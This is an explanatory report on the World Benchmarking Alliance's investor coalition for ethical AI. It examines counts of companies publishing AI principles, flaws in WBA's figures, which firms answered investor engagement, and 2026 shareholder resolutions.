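# Progress reports and results of the World Benchmarking Alliance's Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI

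## The coalition and how its reports are made

The Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI is a group of investors and civil society organisations that presses large technology companies to publish AI principles and show how they apply them. These principles are the rules a company sets itself for developing, using or buying AI. The World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA), a non-profit that scores companies on their social and environmental record, launched the coalition in September 2022 as the Collective Impact Coalition for Digital Inclusion. WBA still convenes the coalition, supplies its data and publishes its results.

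Those results are mostly counts of two kinds. WBA researchers read companies' documents and count how many companies have published certain information about AI. Investors in the coalition track which companies answer their letters, and WBA adds up what the investors report.

### The benchmark behind the campaign

WBA was founded in 2018. It tracks the 2,000 companies it considers most influential for the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and publishes free rankings of them, according to the coalition's launch announcement, reprinted in AIwire's *The World Benchmarking Alliance Announces Coalition to Address AI Ethical Risks* (2022). Its ranking of technology companies is the Digital Inclusion Benchmark. According to the timeline on WBA's *Digital Inclusion Benchmark* page, editions appeared in December 2020, December 2021, March 2023 and January 2026. The first covered 100 companies,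 the second 150, and the last two 200 each.

AI is a small part of what the benchmark measures. Up to 2023, WBA scored companies on four areas: widening access to digital technology, teaching digital skills, making use safe, and innovating openly and ethically. It also scored them on general indicators of human rights, working conditions and business ethics. WBA's *Methodology for the 2026 Digital Inclusion Benchmark* (2024) makes ethical AI a separate indicator and adds a fifth digital area, which covers matters such as taxes, emissions and energy use. The ethical AI indicator is one of three in the innovation area, which carries 16% of the total score. If the three are weighted equally, AI accounts for about 5% of a company's score. A high overall rank is therefore weak evidence of a good record on AI, and the coalition uses only the AI items.

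To qualify for the benchmark, a company must belong to the technology sector, broadly defined, and meet at least one of five tests of influence, such as annual revenue of USD 30 billion or operations in ten countries. The 200 companies include Apple and Microsoft, but also Orange, PayPal and Spotify. Many are telephone operators, chip makers or online shops that mainly buy AI or build it into other products or services.

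The coalition grew out of one finding in the 2021 edition: only 20 of the 150 companies had disclosed a commitment to AI principles. Many companies wrote at length about the benefits of AI, but few did so about its risks, according to WBA's first progress report, *Augmenting Ethical AI* (2023). Of the 100 companies in both the 2020 and 2021 editions, only Adobe had published principles in between, according to WBA's second progress report, *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025).

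WBA already had a format for such cases, the Collective Impact Coalition. WBA's *How bringing stakeholders together can influence companies and facilitate action* describes it as a time-bound group that takes up one weakness exposed by a benchmark and pushes companies to fix it. Asking companies to publish principles was a modest request, and WBA described the principles as a starting point for more specific disclosures.

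### Members and leaders

The campaign began before the coalition was officially announced on 27 September 2022. In April, investors issued a public statement calling on technology companies to commit to AI principles. In August, WBA began writing to the 130 companies that had no such principles, and seven replied at once, AIwire reported.

Sources differ on how many investors belonged at that point. The launch announcement names two lead investors and 29 other financial institutions, with USD 6.3 trillion under management. WBA's 2025 report gives 32 investors and USD 6.9 trillion. The 2023 report gives 33 at launch and 34 a year later, above a table of 32 names, and WBA's *All you need to know about the Collective Impact Coalition* also gives 33. Investors joining around the launch date would explain most of these differences, and none of the results depend on the number. The later accounts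 all give 12 civil society groups.

Membership then grew quickly. WBA counted 50 investors in its annual report for 2023 and 61 in September 2024. As of November 2025 it reported 64 investors with USD 11.3 trillion under management, plus 14 civil society groups, though a footnote marks one of the 64 investors as a former member. The coalition's entry for a 2025 award from Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network, also gives the number of investors as 64 but puts their assets at USD 8.7 trillion. WBA does not explain the difference. Assets under management are everything these firms manage for their clients, so they measure the members' size but not how much of any one technology company they own.

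Two asset managers, Fidelity International and Boston Common Asset Management, have led the investors from the start. Candriam, also an asset manager, joined them in the second phase and brought in an existing investor initiative on facial recognition. Amundi, the largest asset manager in Europe, became the fourth investor co-lead in 2025. Women at the Table has led the civil society members since the launch, and Paradigm Initiative of Nigeria later joined it as co-lead. Membership is free and open to anyone committed to action on ethical AI except operating companies. Four organisations with related campaigns, among them the Investor Alliance for Human Rights, have observer status. WBA introduced this status partly because companies that hear from several groups at once tend to plead "engagement fatigue".

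The coalition's investors handle most of the letters and meetings with companies, while its civil society groups have issued a joint statement, made a submission to the United Nations and spoken at public events. WBA admitted in 2023 that it had found it hard to bring the two groups together. Most of the results in the progress reports come from the investors' work.

WBA divides the campaign into two phases. In Phase I, which began in 2022, the coalition asked companies to publish AI principles. Since Phase II began in February 2024, it has also asked for evidence that companies put those principles into practice.

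### How a round of the campaign works

For a full edition of the benchmark, an outside research provider goes through each company's public reports, policies and web pages, and WBA staff check the results. WBA then sends the company a questionnaire with the answers already filled in, which the company can correct or supplement with further public evidence. A company that does not reply cannot appeal and has to wait for the next edition. Anything the researchers cannot find scores zero, on the reasoning that other companies have managed to publish the same information. WBA's *DIB 2020 Scoring guidelines* (2020) show that the benchmark has relied on public information since its first edition. Between editions, WBA has also run lighter checks on AI alone, in September 2023 and September 2024. It labelled one set of findings preliminary and the other a pilot.

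Investors then choose targets from the companies with gaps. In Phase I they picked 44 of the 150 companies in the 2021 edition, concentrating on those without ethical AI principles. WBA asked them to look in their own portfolios, which was practical because shareholders have a claim on management's time that others lack. It also limits which companies the coalition can reach. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers of AI models, are not on the coalition's list of companies approached, and WBA describes AI start-ups as outside the direct reach of investors in listed shares. When Phase II opened, World Benchmarking Alliance (2024) announced that engagement would extend to all 200 benchmarked companies, but by late 2025 the target list had 81.

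Next, a small group of investors, or sometimes one alone, writes to the company and asks for a meeting. Investors refer to these letters, calls and meetings as "engagement". Four questions guided engagement in Phase I: how the company defines AI and uses it in its business, how it takes ethics into account during development, who is responsible for overseeing this, and whether it was considering a public commitment to principles. From the last question, the company could more or less infer what investors would count as success. In Phase II, investors added requests about oversight, about the procedures for applying principles to products, and about human rights impact assessments, which are structured studies of how a product or activity affects people's rights. They also formed working groups on chip makers, telecom operators and online platforms, where they compare what companies in the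 same industry have told them.

Investors then send WBA written updates and discuss progress on quarterly calls. Members can also check each company's current status on a shared platform. Little of this is made public. The 2023 report gave totals and a few anonymous remarks from the meetings. The 2025 report named the companies that had responded, though WBA counts anything from a bare acknowledgement to a real exchange of views as a response.

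Finally, WBA measures the companies again, and the new data inform the next round of requests. The clearest example so far is from 2023, when WBA found that many companies with AI principles did not explain how they applied them. That finding led to the wider demands of Phase II.

### The four publications

*Augmenting Ethical AI* (September 2023) covers the campaign's first year. It gives response totals, companies' reasons for declining to talk, and the results of a new check of all 200 companies. Its most useful part is a table of the companies that had principles, with a link to each document and yes-or-no marks for features such as an ethics committee.

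A year later, WBA published *New data on ethical AI to ring in the Global Digital Compact* (2024), a short article with a downloadable dataset. WBA timed it for a United Nations summit that was about to adopt the Compact, a framework of international norms for digital technology. The article repeats the 2023 check on the same number of companies, but has no information on which of them had answered investors.

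The main part of *Plugging the AI transparency gap*, published in December 2025, is a table showing which companies responded between 2022 and 2025. The report also has chapters on particular industries and examples of good practice from companies including SAP and Nokia. It repeats the September 2024 figures on the state of disclosure, which were more than a year old by then.

WBA published new scores in January 2026 in the fourth edition of the benchmark, part of a wider study of 2,000 companies. It presented the AI findings under the title *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*. Strictly, these are results of the benchmark rather than the coalition, but they are the first full-edition scores since Phase II began, and the trade outlet Sustainable Investor treated them as a sequel to the December report in *Global Benchmark Highlights AI's Human Rights Blind Spot*.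 Only the 2023 report therefore combines new disclosure data with new engagement results. For later years, the two appear in separate documents.

### Disclosure is not conduct, and WBA is not a bystander

Every figure on companies' AI policies in these publications counts only what companies have made public, which can differ widely from what they do. In 2023, WBA singled out Spotify for its large body of published research on responsible AI and for sharing lessons from an assessment of its own algorithms. But WBA recorded Spotify as having no AI principles because it had not published its internal policy on algorithms. A company that published principles its engineers had never read would have been counted as having them.

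In its 2024 release, WBA called for research to distinguish effective oversight bodies from those that exist "only on paper". But in the same release, WBA was inconsistent about whether it was describing what companies do or what they disclose. It wrote that 16 companies had "conducted" human rights impact assessments of AI, and a few lines later that the other 184 "fail to disclose" how they assess such impacts. The second wording is accurate, because some of the 184 may well carry out assessments and keep them private.

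WBA assesses only disclosures in English, according to its 2026 results page, and it left one company, MegaFon, unscored for that reason. The rule probably affects other companies too, because a firm that publishes its annual report in English but its AI policy only in Chinese or Japanese would lose points while staying in the ranking. The 2026 research guidance on Wikirate, a website that hosts the data, also excludes AI principles that appear only in an annual or sustainability report.

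The other difficulty is that WBA writes the criteria, scores the companies, convenes the investors who press those companies to meet the criteria, collects the investors' reports and then announces how much has improved. In its disclaimer to the PRI award entry, WBA states that it does not act or speak for its members, and that each investor makes its own decisions. That may well be legally correct, but WBA still has an incentive to report improvement, because rising numbers help it recruit members and win recognition. The entry cited WBA's count of companies with principles as evidence of the coalition's worth.

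This is a greater concern for some figures than for others. Anyone can check whether a named company has published AI principles by looking for the document, and WBA publishes its scoring guidelines. An outside provider also does the first reading, which somewhat separates the scoring from the campaign. Outsiders cannot check the engagement results, or the claim that some companies published principles sooner because of the coalition, because both rest on investors' private reports to WBA.

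The arrangement also affects what the counts mean over time. WBA tells companies what it scores, and investors then ask them for much the same items, so a company can publish a set of principles just to end the pressure. This isn't improper, since the whole aim of Phase I was to get companies to publish principles. But with each year of pressure, publication becomes weaker evidence that a company was taking the matter seriously anyway.

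## How many companies published AI principles, and what the coalition can claim

By January 2026, 77 of the 200 companies in the Digital Inclusion Benchmark had published AI principles. In 2020, WBA had found principles at 14 of 100 companies. The increase is real, although WBA changed both the set of companies and the counting rule between those dates. How much the coalition contributed is much less certain. WBA's best-known figure for the coalition's effect is that 19 of 44 targeted companies published their first principles in Phase I, but this is inconsistent with WBA's own tables.

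### The count from 2020 to 2026

WBA's 2025 report gives most of the series up to 2024, and WBA's January 2026 results add the latest count.

| Count published | Companies checked | With AI principles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 100 | 14 | 14% |
| December 2021 | the same 100 | 15 | 15% |
| December 2021 | all 150 in that edition | 20 | 13% |
| March 2023 | 200 | 44 | 22% |
| September 2023 | 200 | 52 | 26% |
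| September 2024 | 200 | 71 | 36% |
| January 2026 | 200 | 77 | 39% |

The growing number of companies holds the percentages down. When WBA enlarged the benchmark from 150 to 200 companies, only five of the newcomers had principles. Among the original 150, 47 had them by September 2023, which is 31% rather than 26%. The first 100 companies moved faster still. WBA's 2025 report puts them at 30 by early 2023, twice the 2021 figure. (In WBA's *Stakeholders can influence company behaviour*, the increase is 14 rather than 15, which would make the total 29.)

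### What WBA accepts as AI principles

In 2023 and 2024, WBA counted a company if it had public AI principles that applied to the whole corporate group. It recorded separately whether the company had written the principles itself and whether they appeared in a separate document. A company could therefore be counted for endorsing another organization's principles, or for setting out its own in a few paragraphs of an annual report.

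In the table of 52 companies in WBA's 2023 report, the entries for Ericsson, Orange and Telenor refer to the European Union's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, and the entry for Telstra refers to the Australian government's principles. For Alibaba, Baidu, Nvidia, SK Telecom, Tencent and Verizon, the table's source is an annual, sustainability or corporate responsibility report.

WBA tightened the rule for the 2026 edition. Its *Digital Inclusion Benchmark 2026 Methodology* (2024) makes commitment to an outside framework a separate item and drops partial scores. Under the research guidance on Wikirate, the company must have developed the principles itself. They can appear on a web page or in a company policy, such as one on human rights or privacy, but not in an annual or sustainability report. The ten companies just named would probably fail if judged only on the documents in the 2023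 table, though some may well have published something better since.

Counting only companies that wrote their own principles gives a closer comparison. For 2024, WBA's data release lists 66 of the 71. The 2023 number has to come from the table, where WBA printed the answers one column too far to the right. For example, WBA's text reports 24 companies with a clear commitment to their principles, but the 24 matching answers appear under the heading "Developed its own principles?". With the columns shifted back, only Ericsson, Nvidia and Telstra lack their own principles, which leaves 49 companies that have them. The series is then 49, 66, 77. It is still imperfect, because the first two figures include some companies whose principles were found only in annual reports, and WBA gave Orange and Telenor credit for their own principles while citing the EU's.

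WBA's July 2026 policy brief, *Closing the workforce blind spot in corporate AI governance*, directly compares the old and new counts without mentioning that the rule changed. It reports that the number of companies with principles rose from 52 in 2023 to 77 in 2025, and the number of Chinese companies from four to six. But three of the four Chinese companies on the 2023 list, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, had their principles in sustainability reports, so the starting figure under the newer rule would have been one. Both comparisons understate progress, so WBA can hardly have made the mistake to flatter the campaign.

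### The slowdown in 2025

Only nine companies published principles for the first time in 2025, against 19 in 2024, according to WBA's January 2026 results. The nine are:

- Analog Devices, a US chip maker
- Digital Realty Trust, which owns data centres
- e&, a telecom group from the United Arab Emirates
- HCL, an Indian IT services company
- Kyocera, a Japanese electronics manufacturer
- Logitech, which makes computer accessories
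- MTN, a South African mobile operator
- ServiceNow, a US business software company
- Tele2, a Swedish telecom operator

Adding the nine first-time publishers to the 71 companies counted in September 2024 gives 80, not 77, and WBA does not explain the difference. The most likely reason is the stricter rule. Removing the five companies that had only endorsed outside principles lowers the starting count to 66 and the total to 75. The other two could be companies that replaced outside principles with their own, which would add them to the total without making them first-time publishers. This is a guess, and other combinations would also give 77.

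There may also be a gap between the periods the two figures cover. The figure of 19 for 2024 matches the rise between September 2023 and September 2024. WBA wrote then that it knew of at least a few more companies planning to announce principles before the end of the year. If "2025" means the calendar year, principles published in the last months of 2024 may be missing from both figures.

Even so, publication probably did slow down. On the closer comparison, the total rose by 17 and then by 11, a milder drop than from 19 to nine. The smaller number of companies left without principles does not explain the slowdown. In September 2023, 148 companies had no principles, and over the following year the number with principles grew by 19, about 13% of that group. A year later, 129 had none, and the nine new publishers were 7% of them. Companies still without public principles in January 2026 included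 the chip companies ASML, SK Hynix and TSMC, as well as Oracle, Spotify and Uber.

### Nineteen of 44

WBA claims that 19 of the 44 companies it targeted (43%) published their first AI principles in Phase I. The claim appears in the 2025 report and the coalition's PRI award entry, but neither lists the 19 companies. The 2023 report, where the number first appeared, doesn't list them either.

The 2023 report shows how WBA arrived at the figure. Fourteen companies from the 2021 edition had newly published principles, and WBA added five that had joined the benchmark in 2023: Capgemini, HPE, Juniper Networks, NXP and Panasonic. But the same report describes the 44 targets as a selection from the 150 companies in the 2021 edition, which did not include those five. By WBA's definitions, the figure should therefore be at most 14 of 44, or 32%.

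The five companies are also poor evidence of new activity. WBA's table dates the principles of Capgemini, HPE, Juniper and NXP to 2021, before the coalition existed, and Panasonic's to 2022. The companies were new to WBA's list mainly because WBA had not assessed them before.

The starting point has a similar problem, because the 2023 report gives the 2021 total as 20 in one place and 33 in another. The original result was clearly 20, and World Benchmarking Alliance (2022) still quoted 20 out of 150 in April 2022. Elsewhere, the 2023 report gives 33 as the number at the coalition's launch in September 2022. This makes more sense, since the table dates the principles of 31 of the original 150 companies to 2021 or earlier, and a couple more could easily have published theirs in early 2022. On that reading, 13 companies joined the list between the 2021 research and the launch. The 2025 report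 still repeats 33 as the figure for 2021.

WBA's 2023 statement that investors approached all 19 is also doubtful. The annex to the 2025 report is supposed to list every company that investors tried to engage, but its 77 names do not include HPE, Juniper, NXP or Panasonic.

The 14 companies from the 2021 edition can be checked in a similar way. The table dates the principles of 16 of the original 150 companies to 2022 or 2023, so the 14 should be among those 16. The annex lists 11 of the 16: Alibaba, Baidu, eBay, Infineon, KPN, Nokia, Palantir, SoftBank, Spark New Zealand, Twilio and Verizon. It does not list Cisco, Dell, Naspers, Xiaomi or Yandex.

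The published records therefore support about 11 of 44, or a quarter. That figure may be too high, because a company whose principles date from 2022 could have published them before any investor wrote to it. It may also be too low, because the annex may be incomplete, since WBA gives the total number of targets as 81. Phase I may also have produced a few more publishers after September 2023, when the PRI entry ends it, because according to the 2025 report it ran into 2024. WBA could settle the matter by publishing the 19 names, with the dates when each company was first contacted and when it published its principles.

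### Did the campaign make companies publish?

A quarter of the targets publishing principles within about a year would still be a good result if the campaign had caused it. The most direct evidence that it sometimes did comes from the companies. According to the 2025 report, some privately confirmed that investor pressure through the coalition had led them to publish principles, or to publish them sooner. This is plausible, because publishing principles takes little work and a letter from several large shareholders can get a half-finished draft onto a board's agenda. But WBA does not name the companies or say how many there were, and a company has some reason to tell its shareholders that they influenced it.

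WBA also points to Cisco, SoftBank and Spark, which took part in the coalition's launch and, according to the 2023 report, published their principles afterwards. We cannot confirm that order from the table, which gives only the year, 2022, for all three. A company willing to appear at the launch of an ethical AI campaign was probably already close to having principles. The 2025 annex lists SoftBank among the companies that never answered investors, which does not suggest a close relationship with the campaign.

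WBA argues more broadly that the companies investors targeted tend to be the ones that published AI principles. The 2025 report calls this a "clear and consistent correlation". Some overlap was bound to occur in Phase I, because investors concentrated on companies without principles, and only those companies could publish for the first time. To show influence, WBA would need to compare the targets with similar companies that nobody approached, which it has not done in its published work.

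The dates in WBA's own table weaken the argument that the coalition prompted companies to adopt AI principles. Of the original 150 companies, three adopted principles in 2020, ten in 2021, 11 in 2022 and five in 2023 up to early September. The slow period that led WBA to form the coalition had ended before the coalition began its work, and the pace hardly changed in the year of the launch. These dates are only a rough guide, because a company may adopt principles before it publishes them. Still, they suggest that companies started adopting principles before investors got involved, which the benchmark totals alone don't show.

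Other pressures on companies grew at the same time. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two months after the coalition's launch, and companies had to explain what they were doing with AI. The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the EU's AI Act in June 2023. Companies also copy one another, and once most large competitors have a page of AI principles, a company without one begins to look odd. WBA also wrote to companies itself and scored them in public, so only part of its own pressure came through investors.

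In its July 2026 brief, written largely for policymakers, WBA gave governments most of the credit for companies' adoption of AI principles. It found principles at 64% of the Japanese companies it assessed and 18% of the Chinese ones, and suggested that Japan's early national guidelines may explain its lead. It also linked fairly consistent uptake in the EU to the AI Act and company reporting rules. It mentioned investor pressure only for the United States, where it said this pressure and the risk of lawsuits were "potentially" driving the better performers. Yet four months earlier, WBA had written in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that company transparency improves "most reliably through direct engagement". Government policy and direct engagement can both contribute, but WBA has not published evidence showing which matters more.

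The existing evaluations are also little help in judging whether the coalition influenced companies. WBA's March 2025 review of its coalitions, *Mobilising multi-stakeholder networks for corporate accountability through our Collective Impact Coalitions (CICs)*, cites the ethical AI coalition as proof that simple goals bring tangible results. The researchers sat in on meetings and interviewed WBA staff and some participants, which is a reasonable way to learn how a coalition works but can't show whether companies would have acted anyway. According to WBA's summary, an outside evaluation of WBA as a whole by Ploeg, Goburdhun and colleagues (2023) found only that pressure from investors and others "has clear potential".

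### The new publishers of 2025 as a test

WBA has named the nine companies that published AI principles in 2025 and the companies that investors targeted, so we can roughly compare the targets that answered investors with those that did not. Six of the nine had been targets. HCL, Logitech, ServiceNow and Tele2 had answered investors at some point since 2022, while Analog Devices and MTN had not. So four of the 52 companies that answered published principles in 2025, as did two of the 25 that did not, or 8% of each group.

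Of the 77 targets, 30 already had principles by September 2023, so they could not publish them for the first time in 2025. Talking to investors appears to have made no difference when these companies are included, but the result changes without them.

| Group | No principles in September 2023 | First published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets that answered investors | 28 | 4 (14%) |
| Targets that did not answer | 19 | 2 (11%) |
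| Companies not targeted | 101 | 3 (3%) |

The gap between the two groups of targets is too small to support a conclusion. If one of the four companies that answered and published principles had not answered, the publication rate would be 11% among companies that answered and 15% among those that didn't. Both groups are also still too large, because they include companies that first published between September 2023 and September 2024. WBA records only whether a company answered at any time in three years, so some may have answered after deciding to publish, perhaps because they then had something to show. Companies that didn't reply, such as MTN and Analog Devices, may still have read the letters and acted on them.

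Six of the 47 companies that investors targeted published AI principles, compared with three of the 101 they did not target. If the nine publishers had been spread at random, a split at least this favourable to the targets would have come up only about 3% of the time. But investors chose companies they owned shares in, and many of these are large, well-known firms that also hear about AI from customers, regulators and other shareholders. Such firms might well publish sooner than others even without a letter from the coalition.

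## Which companies answered investors and which did not

By late November 2025, 52 companies had replied to letters from the coalition's investors, and 31 of those had agreed to a meeting. Another 25, including Apple, Meta and Nvidia, had never answered. The 52 include Amazon and Alphabet, which did little more than acknowledge the letters.

### The first year and the dispute over materiality

The first response figures appeared in September 2023. According to the summary of WBA's 2023 report, investors approached 44 companies, of which 28 responded and 11 either did not reply or declined to talk. The body of the report gives the same 28 and 11 but a total of 41. Both totals exceed the 39 companies accounted for. Investors may have been waiting for replies from the rest, though WBA does not say so. It did not name the 11, describing them only as prominent companies from North America, Asia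 and Europe, in industries including online shopping, hospitality, chips and streaming.

Companies that refused to talk often argued that the risks of AI did not apply to their business or were not "material" to it, meaning not important enough to concern investors. Investors heard this most from media and communications firms that build equipment or networks for internet and television access. WBA replied that such firms are known to use AI in many ways, such as content recommendations, voice control and chatbots, and that they advertise some of these uses on their own websites. It also cited "double materiality", the idea that a company should report how it affects people and the environment as well as what affects its profits.

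The examples counter the claim that AI does not apply to these companies, but they don't show that the risks are large. A cable operator with a customer service chatbot could reasonably think that its shareholders have more important concerns. Double materiality is a better reply because it counts harm to customers even when the company loses no money. But a company has to accept that standard first, and US securities law, unlike the EU's reporting rules, does not require it to. WBA's best argument was probably that it was asking for very little, since even a company with modest AI risks can publish a page of principles.

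Many hardware companies made the same argument in Phase II, according to WBA's 2025 report. They told investors that they didn't need a public commitment because they used AI only internally and to a limited extent. One chip company said its role was limited to making chips efficient, fast and reliable for the firms that develop AI. WBA pointed out that Nvidia and Qualcomm, which are also chip companies, have detailed AI policies. Nvidia, however, never answered the investors.

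### How little a response can mean

WBA's main result for 2025 is that 52 of 76 companies (68%) responded, but this count includes companies that sent only an acknowledgement. Agreeing to meet is a better measure of dialogue, and 31 companies (41%) did so. WBA's annual report for 2025 states that "more than half" of the 76 companies entered into dialogue, which is true only if an acknowledgement counts as dialogue.

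The 68% also covers everything since 2022, so a company that met investors once in 2023 and then ignored them still counts as responsive. The coalition's PRI award entry, written a few months before the 2025 report, gives figures for Phase II alone. Of the 80 companies investors had targeted, 37 (46%) had answered their letters and 26 (about a third) were in active dialogue.

We also can't tell whether companies have become more willing to respond. The response rate has barely changed since 2023, when it was 64% or 68%, depending on which total is right. But WBA may have changed what it counts as a response. In 2023, it put companies that explicitly declined to talk in the same group as those that stayed silent. Under the 2025 definition, a polite refusal could count as a response.

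### The 25 companies that did not answer

The annex to the 2025 report shows which companies answered investors and which took part in WBA's own research for the Digital Inclusion Benchmark.

| Who the company answered | Number | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Investors and WBA | 34 | Including Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Samsung, SAP and Tencent |
| Investors only | 18 | Including ASML, Broadcom, Micron, ServiceNow, TSMC and Uber |
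| WBA only | 16 | Airbnb, AMD, América Móvil, Apple, Bharti Airtel, Deutsche Telekom, eBay, Jio, Mercado Libre, Meta, MTN, Nvidia, Oracle, SoftBank, Spotify, Twilio |
| Neither | 9 | Akamai, Analog Devices, Booking Holdings, DiDi, JD.com, Netflix, Pinduoduo, Rogers, Snap |

These add up to 77 companies, not 76. The main text also gives different numbers for the companies that answered only one side, with 17 answering only investors and 19 answering only WBA. The text counts 25 companies that never responded, which matches the annex but not the text's own total, since 76 minus 52 is 24. The differences are small, but they suggest that WBA updated the table without updating the text.

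Some individual entries are more doubtful. In the text, WBA describes the ride-hailing company Grab as "unresponsive or uninterested", but the annex lists it as answering both investors and WBA. WBA also describes large hardware companies that would not engage, even where a first conversation in 2024 had been productive, and names Apple and Nvidia as examples of unresponsive companies. If either of them had such a conversation, it should count as a responder. In its annual report, WBA praised ASML, TSMC and Micron for responding to its benchmarking, but according to the annex, none of them did.

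Answering WBA is also weak evidence of openness about AI. WBA gave credit for feedback on any part of its benchmark research, so a company could earn it by correcting an entry about digital skills. WBA concludes that some companies prefer a private conversation with shareholders and others a public assessment, and that a campaign should use both. This is plausible, but the requests may simply have gone to different departments. Letters from shareholders usually go to the investor relations team, which can bring in the company's AI or human rights staff or keep investors away from them.

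WBA doesn't quote any of the 25 silent companies on why they didn't respond. The materiality argument may explain some of the silence, but WBA doesn't name the companies that made it, and some of them did talk to the coalition. Some of the telecom operators that ignored the coalition have met other investor groups about related topics, so their silence doesn't always mean they refuse to discuss these topics with shareholders.

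### Which industries were most willing to talk

WBA gives response figures for three industries. Subtracting these from the annex totals leaves about 20 other companies, mainly in retail, streaming, travel and transport.

| Industry | Approached | Answered investors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and chips | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Telecoms | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Software and platforms | 17 | 10 | 59% |
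| Other industries | 20 | 11 | 55% |

The hardware industry had a high response rate, but the four companies that did not answer included Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, and AMD, one of its main rivals. The other two were Analog Devices and Apple. The five telecom operators that did not answer were Deutsche Telekom, América Móvil in Mexico, MTN in South Africa, and Bharti Airtel and Jio in India. WBA classed Rogers, a Canadian mobile and cable operator, as an entertainment company. Counting it as a telecom operator would lower the telecom response rate slightly, to 15 of 21.

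WBA found companies outside the core technology industries less willing to talk, but by these figures they did only slightly worse than software companies. No streaming or entertainment company answered, and Uber was the only ride-hailing firm to maintain an active dialogue. Nintendo, which WBA classes as a hardware company, spoke constructively with both investors and WBA although it has no AI policy. It avoids using generative AI to design its games, partly because of intellectual property concerns, so it may have found the conversation easier than companies that are adding AI to their products.

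US companies also appear to have been less responsive than others. Of the 31 in the annex, 18 answered investors (58%), compared with 34 of the 46 companies from other countries (74%). Among platform companies, WBA also found that those based outside the US, such as Alibaba and Tencent, were generally more responsive.

### Only Microsoft among the giants

The largest technology companies were the hardest for investors to engage. Of the world's five largest, by either revenue or market value, only Microsoft engaged in substance. It shared detailed information and let investors speak to its Chief Responsible AI Officer. According to WBA, none of the other US "hyperscalers" went beyond "cursory acknowledgment" in Phase II. The term usually refers to very large cloud computing companies, but WBA also applies it to Apple and Meta.

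The annex lists Alphabet and Amazon as responders because an acknowledgement counts as a response. Either company may also have said more in Phase I. Three months later, WBA wrote in its annual report that Amazon, Apple, Meta and Alphabet had "declined to participate". That is a fairer description of what investors got from them, but it contradicts the annex, where Amazon and Alphabet have the same mark as Microsoft.

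The overall response rate hides this problem because it counts every company equally. A reply from the satellite operator Eutelsat raises the rate as much as one from Alphabet, whose decisions about AI affect billions of people. A very large company also has less to fear from a group of shareholders with small stakes. According to WBA, companies that answered only its researchers had on average twice the revenue of those that answered only investors, although a few hyperscalers account for most of that gap.

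### Companies that talk and companies that publish

Whether a company answers investors is a fairly poor indicator of whether it has published AI principles. The contract chipmaker TSMC, the chip-equipment maker ASML, the memory chipmaker SK Hynix and Uber all answered investors but still had no public AI principles in January 2026, according to Sustainable Investor.

Deutsche Telekom never answered the investors, although it took part in WBA's research. It had adopted AI principles in 2018 and was one of only three companies, with Microsoft and Telefónica, to earn full marks on WBA's trial AI indicator in 2023. It may have felt that it had already published what the investors wanted. eBay, Meta, Nvidia, SoftBank and Twilio also had AI principles by September 2023 and did not answer the investors.

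Companies that already had ethical AI principles answered investors somewhat more often. Of the 30 companies in the annex that had principles in September 2023, 24 answered (80%), compared with 28 of the 47 that had none (60%). The gap is small enough that it could be chance. But companies with something to show may find it easier to accept a meeting, which would mean that the companies that most needed persuading were also the hardest to reach.

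### What the coalition changed

In February 2024, investors issued a new statement to open Phase II. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *WBA, investors and civil society call on tech companies* (2024) warned that companies without strong AI policies and controls could lose revenue and damage their reputations. Companies that considered AI immaterial could less easily dismiss this financial argument.

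The target list grew from 44 companies to 81. In Phase II, investors also asked for evidence of implementation, so they had reason to approach companies that already had principles. Investors may not yet have contacted the four targets missing from the annex.

The industry working groups more directly addressed what investors had heard from companies, because companies in the same industry tend to give similar reasons for doing little. WBA also suggested working through trade associations. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip makers, published ethical guidelines on surveillance and policing in 2021, and WBA thought similar guidelines on AI could help. Such guidelines could suit chip companies that see AI ethics as their customers' responsibility, since an industry standard could set out what chip companies should expect of those customers.

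Two other changes dealt with overlapping campaigns. The merger with Candriam's facial recognition initiative brought in investors who had already sought talks with companies selling that technology and could question them about a specific risk. Observer status went to the Investor Alliance for Human Rights, Heartland Initiative, the Emerging Markets Investor Alliance and Corporance, a Spanish firm that advises shareholders on how to vote. WBA reports no case in which either change led a silent company to begin talking.

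The biggest change from the first report to the 2025 report was that the latter named companies. The World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) said when it published the report that this openness was needed to encourage future engagement. Naming companies probably puts some pressure on those that care about their reputation, but WBA weakened the effect by putting the names in an annex and giving Amazon and Alphabet the same mark as companies that held real discussions. A table that separated meetings from acknowledgements would have been more useful to investors and more embarrassing for the companies.

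### Escalation in 2026

WBA concluded in December 2025 that dialogue alone would not be enough and called for "escalation" when a company will not engage. It proposed approaching boards directly, publicly naming companies that do not respond, and filing shareholder resolutions, which are proposals that investors put to a vote at a company's annual meeting. WBA recommended resolutions where a very influential company discloses little and there is clear evidence of risk or harm.

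Several coalition members filed resolutions on AI for the 2026 season. They appear in the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility's *2026 Proxy Resolutions and Voting Guide* (2026), which lists proposals by members of that US shareholder network:

- At Alphabet, the Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE) asked for formal oversight of AI by the board's audit committee, after Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from the duties of two board committees.
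- Vancity asked Alphabet for an outside assessment of how to limit false information from its generative AI.
- Zevin Asset Management, joined by Boston Common and others, asked Alphabet to report on the risk that governments or other customers could misuse data on its services.
- At Meta, Mercy Investment Services asked for an assessment of the company's use of chatbot conversations to personalise advertising and content.

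All four resolutions were listed as "filed" on 20 February 2026. The investors filed them in their own names, and the guide does not link them to the coalition. These investors might well have filed them without the coalition. Mercy alone filed or joined at least 20 resolutions that season, on subjects including pesticides and political donations. Meta is the only one of the 25 silent companies that the guide shows facing an AI resolution from a coalition member. The other three resolutions went to Alphabet, which the coalition officially counts as a responder. In its resolution, SHARE praised eBay, another of the 25, for giving a board committee responsibility for AI.

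NorthStar Asset Management, which is not a coalition member, cited WBA's 2024 dataset in a shareholder resolution asking the software company Salesforce to report on whether its AI business complies with its human rights commitments. Salesforce was among the companies that had answered the coalition's investors.

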